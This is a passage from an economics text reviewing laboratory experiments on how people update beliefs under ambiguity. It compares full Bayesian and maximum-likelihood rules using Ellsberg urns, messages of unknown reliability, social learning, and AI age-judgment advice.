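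Maximum likelihood would not fix learning in the example with ambiguous accuracy either. After ten purchases and ten sales, two accounts tie for the best fit, one in which all the buyers were accurate and one in which all the sellers were. They give the same extremes, 0.04 and 0.96. One more purchase breaks the tie, and the public would then keep only the first account and put the chance that the share is worth 1 at 0.97, though purchases outnumber sales by only eleven to ten. With a likelihood threshold of 0.5, it would keep both accounts, and its range would still be 0.04 to 0.97.

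## Experiments on which updating rule people use

Only people's choices can show which updating rule they follow, and Ellsberg's urn of 90 balls offers a simple test. When told that the drawn ball is not yellow, a bettor who updates every prior bets on red, while one who uses maximum likelihood bets on black.

### Ellsberg's urn with one more question

In the late 1990s Cohen, Gilboa, Jaffray and Schmeidler gave this test to 106 economics undergraduates, 44 in individual interviews and 62 in writing. The prize was a hypothetical 1,000 French francs. The students first made Ellsberg's two choices. They then learned that the ball had been drawn and was not yellow, and chose again between red and black. Seventy students made the usual Ellsberg choices, and the table shows what they chose after the news.

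| Choice after "not yellow" | Interviewed | In writing | Rule it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 19 | 23 | Full Bayesian |
| Black | 9 | 8 | Maximum likelihood |
| Indifferent or undecided | 2 | 9 | Neither |

Bets on red outnumber bets on black by about five to two. Most of these students clearly did not use strict maximum likelihood, but it is less clear that they updated every prior. A likelihood-ratio updater who thinks any number of black balls is possible also bets on red if her threshold is below one half. So does a student who ignores the news and repeats her earlier answer. Hanany and Klibanoff's rules also lead to red, since the student planned to bet on red when yellow paid nothing.

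The experimenters thought that different rules might suit different kinds of learning. Dubois and Prade had argued that full Bayesian updating suits someone who only asks what her present beliefs imply about the balls that are not yellow, and that maximum likelihood suits someone who treats the news as evidence about the urn. The question the students answered mixes the two. An investor studying decades of returns is gathering evidence, so the students' answers may not apply to her.

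### Messages that may be false

*Ambiguous Information and Dilation* (Shishkin and Ortoleva, 2019) reports an experiment that closely resembles the example of the witness to the coin toss, whose reliability nobody knows. Shishkin and Ortoleva offered 91 Princeton undergraduates a $20 bet on the colour of a ball from an urn with 50 balls of each colour. A computer then displayed a message naming the colour of the ball. Whether the message was true depended on a chip drawn from a bag of 100 chips in two colours, and the subjects did not know how many there were of each. Before and after the message, they measured the sure amount of money that each subject found as good as the bet.

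As in the witness example, full Bayesian and maximum likelihood updating both imply dilation, meaning that either message widens the known chance of one half into a range. An ambiguity-averse subject should therefore value the bet less after either message. The experiment tests this prediction but cannot distinguish between the two rules.

Subjects also stated how much they valued a bet on an urn of unknown composition, which showed their attitude to ambiguity. Shishkin and Ortoleva dropped two subjects who repeatedly gave answers that made no sense, and divided the other 89 into three groups.

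| Change in the value of the bet after the message | Ambiguity averse (35) | Neutral (37) | Ambiguity seeking (17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fell | 31% | 3% | 12% |
| Stayed the same | 57% | 68% | 29% |
| Rose | 11% | 30% | 59% |

The ambiguity-averse subjects valued the unknown urn at a median of $2.50 less than the known one. If they had treated the bag of chips the same way, the message should have lowered their valuations by about as much, but the median change was zero. Half of them also put no value on avoiding the message, although 37% would have given up some money to avoid it. Subjects who liked ambiguity raised their valuations by a median of $1, but there were only 17 of them. One noisy answer about the known urn could also have made a subject seem both to like ambiguity and to react to the message.

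Hanany and Klibanoff's idea that people stick to a plan would account for both groups. Before seeing the message, a cautious subject can plan to bet on the same colour whatever it says, which keeps her chance of winning at exactly one half. A subject who likes ambiguity can plan to bet on the colour the message names, which could win almost every time. However, Shishkin and Ortoleva point out that in two experiments, by Dominiak, Duersch and Lefort in 2012 and by Bleichrodt and colleagues in 2018, people tended to ignore what a bet would have paid in events already ruled out, even when that meant changing their plans.

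Shishkin and Ortoleva also suggest that people choose whether to take in a message, and ignore it if it can only hurt them. Simple inattention explains the results less well, because most of the ambiguity-seeking subjects did react to the messages.

The subjects also bet on an urn whose composition they did not know, with messages of the same kind. Of the ambiguity-averse subjects, 34% raised their valuations and 17% lowered them. Theory permits this if, for example, a subject thinks either that 30% of the balls are red and messages are true 70% of the time, or that 70% are red and messages are true 30% of the time. After the message "red", the chance of red is one half in both cases, so the ambiguity disappears. It is hard to see why anyone would link the urn and the bag in this way, and the result may mean only that some people find any message reassuring.

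These findings matter for prices because the discount that Epstein and Schneider's traders demand before the news depends on dilation. Traders who behaved like most of the ambiguity-averse Princeton students would not demand this discount. Several models of contracts and persuasion under ambiguity also depend on dilation.

### Sources of unknown accuracy

People may not know how accurate a source is. Suppose a share is equally likely to be worth 1 or 0, and a source is equally likely to be right 50% or 90% of the time. A Bayesian treats the source as right 70% of the time and values the share at 0.70 after good news and 0.30 after bad. A cautious owner who updates prior by prior treats good news as 50% reliable and bad news as 90% reliable, and so values the share at 0.50 and 0.10. Maximum likelihood updating gives the same values as updating prior by prior.

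Liang (2025), in *Learning from Unknown Information Sources*, compared people's reactions to uncertain sources with this kind of medium-accuracy benchmark. Subjects knew the odds that the source was accurate in some cases but not in others. They reacted less to uncertain sources than the benchmark requires, and the shortfall was larger for good news. That difference fits a cautious full Bayesian, but such a person would react too strongly to bad news, whereas Liang's subjects reacted too weakly.

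Liang explains the results with two traits. When people are unsure how accurate news is, they are insensitive to differences in its accuracy, which weakens their reaction to all news. They also dislike the uncertainty, which makes them give good news less weight than bad. This dislike alone would not explain the weak reaction to bad news.

Unclear accuracy also disrupted updating in other experiments, though they measured different things. Epstein and Halevy used signals that were always informative, but to an unknown degree, and found that subjects departed further from Bayes' rule than they did with clear signals. Kellner, Le Quement and Riener (2022), in *Reacting to ambiguous messages*, used three messages, one of which was clearly informative. Reactions varied with people's attitude to ambiguity, and were similar whether the odds of accuracy were unknown or merely complicated. This similarity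 suggests that part of what looks like ambiguity aversion is difficulty with two-stage probabilities.

### A stranger's prediction and one's own signal

Many laboratory studies of herding cannot distinguish between updating rules. In the standard design, which Anderson and Holt introduced in 1997, people take turns guessing which of two urns the experimenter is using, and each sees one private draw. If all draws are equally reliable, the best guess is the urn that more of the known draws favour, whether each draw is right 55% or 95% of the time. Making the reliability ambiguous therefore does not change anyone's best guess, whichever updating rule they use.

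*Non-Bayesian updating in a social learning experiment* (De Filippis, Guarino, Jehiel and Kitagawa, 2022) reports an experiment in which people predict the value of a good in sequence. The second person predicts it twice, first after seeing her predecessor's prediction and again after seeing a private signal of her own. The experimenters can therefore measure how far the signal moves her belief separately from how far she trusted her predecessor.

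Suppose that a signal is right 70% of the time. Bayes' rule then multiplies or divides the odds by 7/3. If someone's odds change by a factor of (7/3)^w, then w is the weight she gives the signal. A Bayesian's weight is 1, even if she suspects that the predecessor was careless, because her first belief already allows for that. De Filippis and colleagues found that subjects gave the signal about the Bayesian weight when it confirmed their first belief, and more weight than that when it contradicted the belief.

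A small example shows how a likelihood-based rule can produce this pattern. Suppose the good is worth 0 or 100 with equal chances, and the predecessor predicted a value above 50. She may have followed a signal that is right 70% of the time. Or she may have been careless, in which case she predicts above 50 with probability 45%, below 50 with probability 45%, and exactly 50 otherwise. The second person loses money in proportion to the square of her error. The Bayesian in the table gives the two explanations equal prior probability, and the other two people have no prior over them.

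| Rule | First belief | After a confirming signal | After a contradicting signal | Weight, confirming | Weight, contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Bayesian prior | 61 | 78 | 40 | 1 | 1 |
| Full Bayesian updating, worst case | 50 | 70 | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum likelihood on all the evidence | 70 | 84 | 30 | 1 | 2 |

A prediction above 50 is slightly more likely from a sensible predecessor (probability 0.5) than from a careless one (0.45), so a maximum likelihood updater trusts it fully and answers 70. If her own signal then contradicts the prediction, the two together are more likely with a careless predecessor (0.225) than with a sensible one (0.21). She therefore concludes that her predecessor was careless, ignores the prediction and relies on her own signal alone. Her answer falls from 70 to 30, whereas a Bayesian who started at 70 would move to 50. If her signal confirms the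 prediction, she still trusts her predecessor and updates by Bayes' rule. As with the diner who saw the crowd before her own signal, the rule works this way only if she reassesses all the evidence when her signal arrives.

The cautious full Bayesian errs in the opposite direction. She never drops either account, so after a contradicting signal her range is 30 to 50, and the answer with the smallest worst-case loss is 50, where she began. De Filippis and colleagues therefore reject full Bayesian updating and favour a generalisation of maximum likelihood based on a likelihood-ratio test. They ran a second experiment to test that model directly, and the results supported it.

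In the example, someone who uses the likelihood rule with a threshold below about 0.78 keeps both accounts throughout and answers like the cautious full Bayesian, so the rule explains the pattern only with a stricter threshold. A full Bayesian who judged each answer by its best case instead of its worst would also say 70, then 84 or 30, the same answers as the maximum likelihood updater. The pattern is therefore evidence against combining full Bayesian updating with caution, a combination that nearly all the models of markets and crowds use.

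People seem to explain away those who disagree with them. Cheng, DeJarnette and Wang (2022), in *Asymmetric Failure of Bayesian Updating and the Echo Chamber Effect*, had each subject draw a ball from one of two digital urns and then read a report from another subject, who might have drawn from the other urn. By the standard of Bayes' rule, 71% of those who received new information misjudged where it came from. They too readily assumed that conflicting reports came from the other urn and that agreeing reports came from their own. A Bayesian would also think the other urn more likely after a conflicting report, but would adjust less than these subjects did.

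### A recommendation from a machine

In all of these tasks the experimenter describes the possible explanations for the evidence. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (data-generating process), Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026) instead studied advice whose workings the subjects did not know. In each of 160 rounds, 377 US residents looked at a photograph of a face and stated the probability that the person was over 21. An AI system then announced "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and they could revise their answer. About half of the participants learned how accurate the system was, and the rest learned nothing about its accuracy.

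The system's advice moved answers by an average of seven percentage points towards the recommendation. People whose first answer was extreme and conflicted with the recommendation moved most. Those in the middle moved less, and those whose first answer was extreme and agreed with the recommendation hardly moved. Bayes' rule with a fixed accuracy instead moves people most when they are undecided.

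The experiment was not designed to test models with sets of priors, but the table shows what they imply. It assumes that the system is right between 50% and 90% of the time, that it has just said "More likely Over 21", and that participants want to avoid large squared errors.

| First answer | Bayesian, accuracy 70% | Full Bayesian updating, worst case | Maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 50% | 10% |
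| 40% | 61% | 50% | 40% |
| 80% | 90% | 80% | 97% |

Maximum likelihood updating predicts the opposite of the observed pattern. Someone who is nearly sure that the face belongs to a teenager can best explain the advice "Over 21" by assuming that the system is useless, so she ignores it, while someone who already agrees with the advice concludes that the system is excellent. The cautious full Bayesian matches the pattern, because she does not move when the advice agrees with her and moves a lot when it conflicts with a strong belief. But she moves too much, and doubt about accuracy cannot be the whole explanation, because participants who knew the system's accuracy behaved in the same way.

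Kovach and colleagues get a better fit from a simpler rule that needs no set of priors. A person finds the belief nearest to her own that agrees with the recommendation and moves part of the way to it. If the recommendation agrees with any belief of at least 50%, someone at 10% moves part of the way to 50%, and someone at 80% doesn't move. This rule predicted average answers better than a flexible version of Bayes' rule, using one parameter where the Bayesian version has three. Individuals varied a good deal. Nearly all participants moved further when the advice conflicted more strongly with their first answer, but only 47% had a clear point beyond which agreeing advice had no effect.

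In both this experiment and the one with predecessors, people gave information more weight when it contradicted what they already thought, but different rules fit the results. Maximum likelihood updating fits the people who estimated the value of a good, and cautious full Bayesian updating fits those who judged faces. Neither rule fits both groups. The people valuing the good had doubtful earlier information and a clear new signal, whereas for those judging faces the new information was doubtful. Someone who tests accounts of the doubtful source should treat these cases differently, but people seem to have responded to the contradiction itself.

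### Too much reaction or too little

Researchers also disagree about how strongly people react to new signals. Moreno and Rosokha, whose subjects learned from a sequence of draws, found that people give new signals too much weight under ambiguity. Li and Wilde found that people adjust too little and treat good and bad news alike.

Part of the gap may come from differences in the starting beliefs that experimenters attribute to subjects. Suppose an urn holds 100 red and blue balls in unknown proportions, and the first draw is red. If every number of red balls was equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule raises the chance of red on the next draw from 0.50 to 0.67. If a coin toss had decided the colour of each ball, the chance rises only to 0.505. A person who says 0.58 therefore underreacts under the first assumption and overreacts under the second. Experimenters who tell subjects nothing about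 the proportions have to estimate or assume their starting belief, so they can find either underreaction or overreaction in the same answers.

The kind of evidence may matter too, because people may trust a pattern they have seen more than a source they cannot check. Kovach and colleagues cite an experiment by Afrouzi and others in which participants saw 40 past values of a series, without knowing the process behind it, and overreacted to recent values when they forecast the next ones. Moreno and Rosokha's subjects also watched outcomes for themselves. In Liang's experiment, where someone else supplied the information, subjects reacted too weakly. Radiologists in a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues likewise gave too little weight to AI advice about X-rays.

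Whether people react differently to good and bad news should depend on what they stand to gain, as it did for buyers and sellers in the laboratory markets. A cautious person who is paid only for an accurate estimate would treat both kinds of news alike, because neither is better for her.

### From urns to investors and crowds

The stakes in these experiments are small. The Princeton students went home with an average of $35, and Ellsberg's extra question paid nothing. Ignoring a puzzling message about a $20 bet takes little effort and loses little money, but someone with her savings at risk might think harder about it or pay for advice. The most direct check outside the laboratory is Liang's finding that share prices react to forecasts from analysts with no track record in the same way as subjects react to uncertain sources. This supports the laboratory results, but new analysts may also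 be less accurate, and a market of plain Bayesians would then react weakly to their forecasts too.

Experiments use urns because an experimenter who controls the balls knows what the subjects know and can calculate what each rule predicts. Experiments with real assets lack this control, but the ambiguity need not be smaller. In *The Effect of Learning on Ambiguity Attitudes*, Baillon, Bleichrodt, Keskin and colleagues (2017) asked people at what prices they would sell options on newly listed companies, which have no past returns to learn from, and found that they perceived substantial ambiguity.

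A more serious limit is that the experiments are short. A subject usually updates on one message or a short run of draws. We can learn something from this about how traders might react to a single report, but very little about when an investor with 50 years of returns will buy shares, which depends heavily on her updating rule.

The mix of updating rules also matters, and its effect differs between markets and crowds. Suppose most traders update every prior and a quarter use maximum likelihood, roughly as among Cohen and colleagues' students. In Epstein and Schneider's market with one report, a surprise of +1 leads the majority to raise its valuation of the share by 0.25 and the minority by 0.67. If the minority is risk-neutral and has enough money to hold all the shares, the price rises by 0.67. Both groups lower their valuations by 0.67 after a surprise of −1, so the price reacts equally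 to good and bad news of this size, although most traders react more strongly to bad news. In a queue outside a restaurant, nobody can outbid anyone else, but if even a quarter of the diners follow their own signal when it conflicts with the crowd, their choices keep revealing information to everyone behind them.
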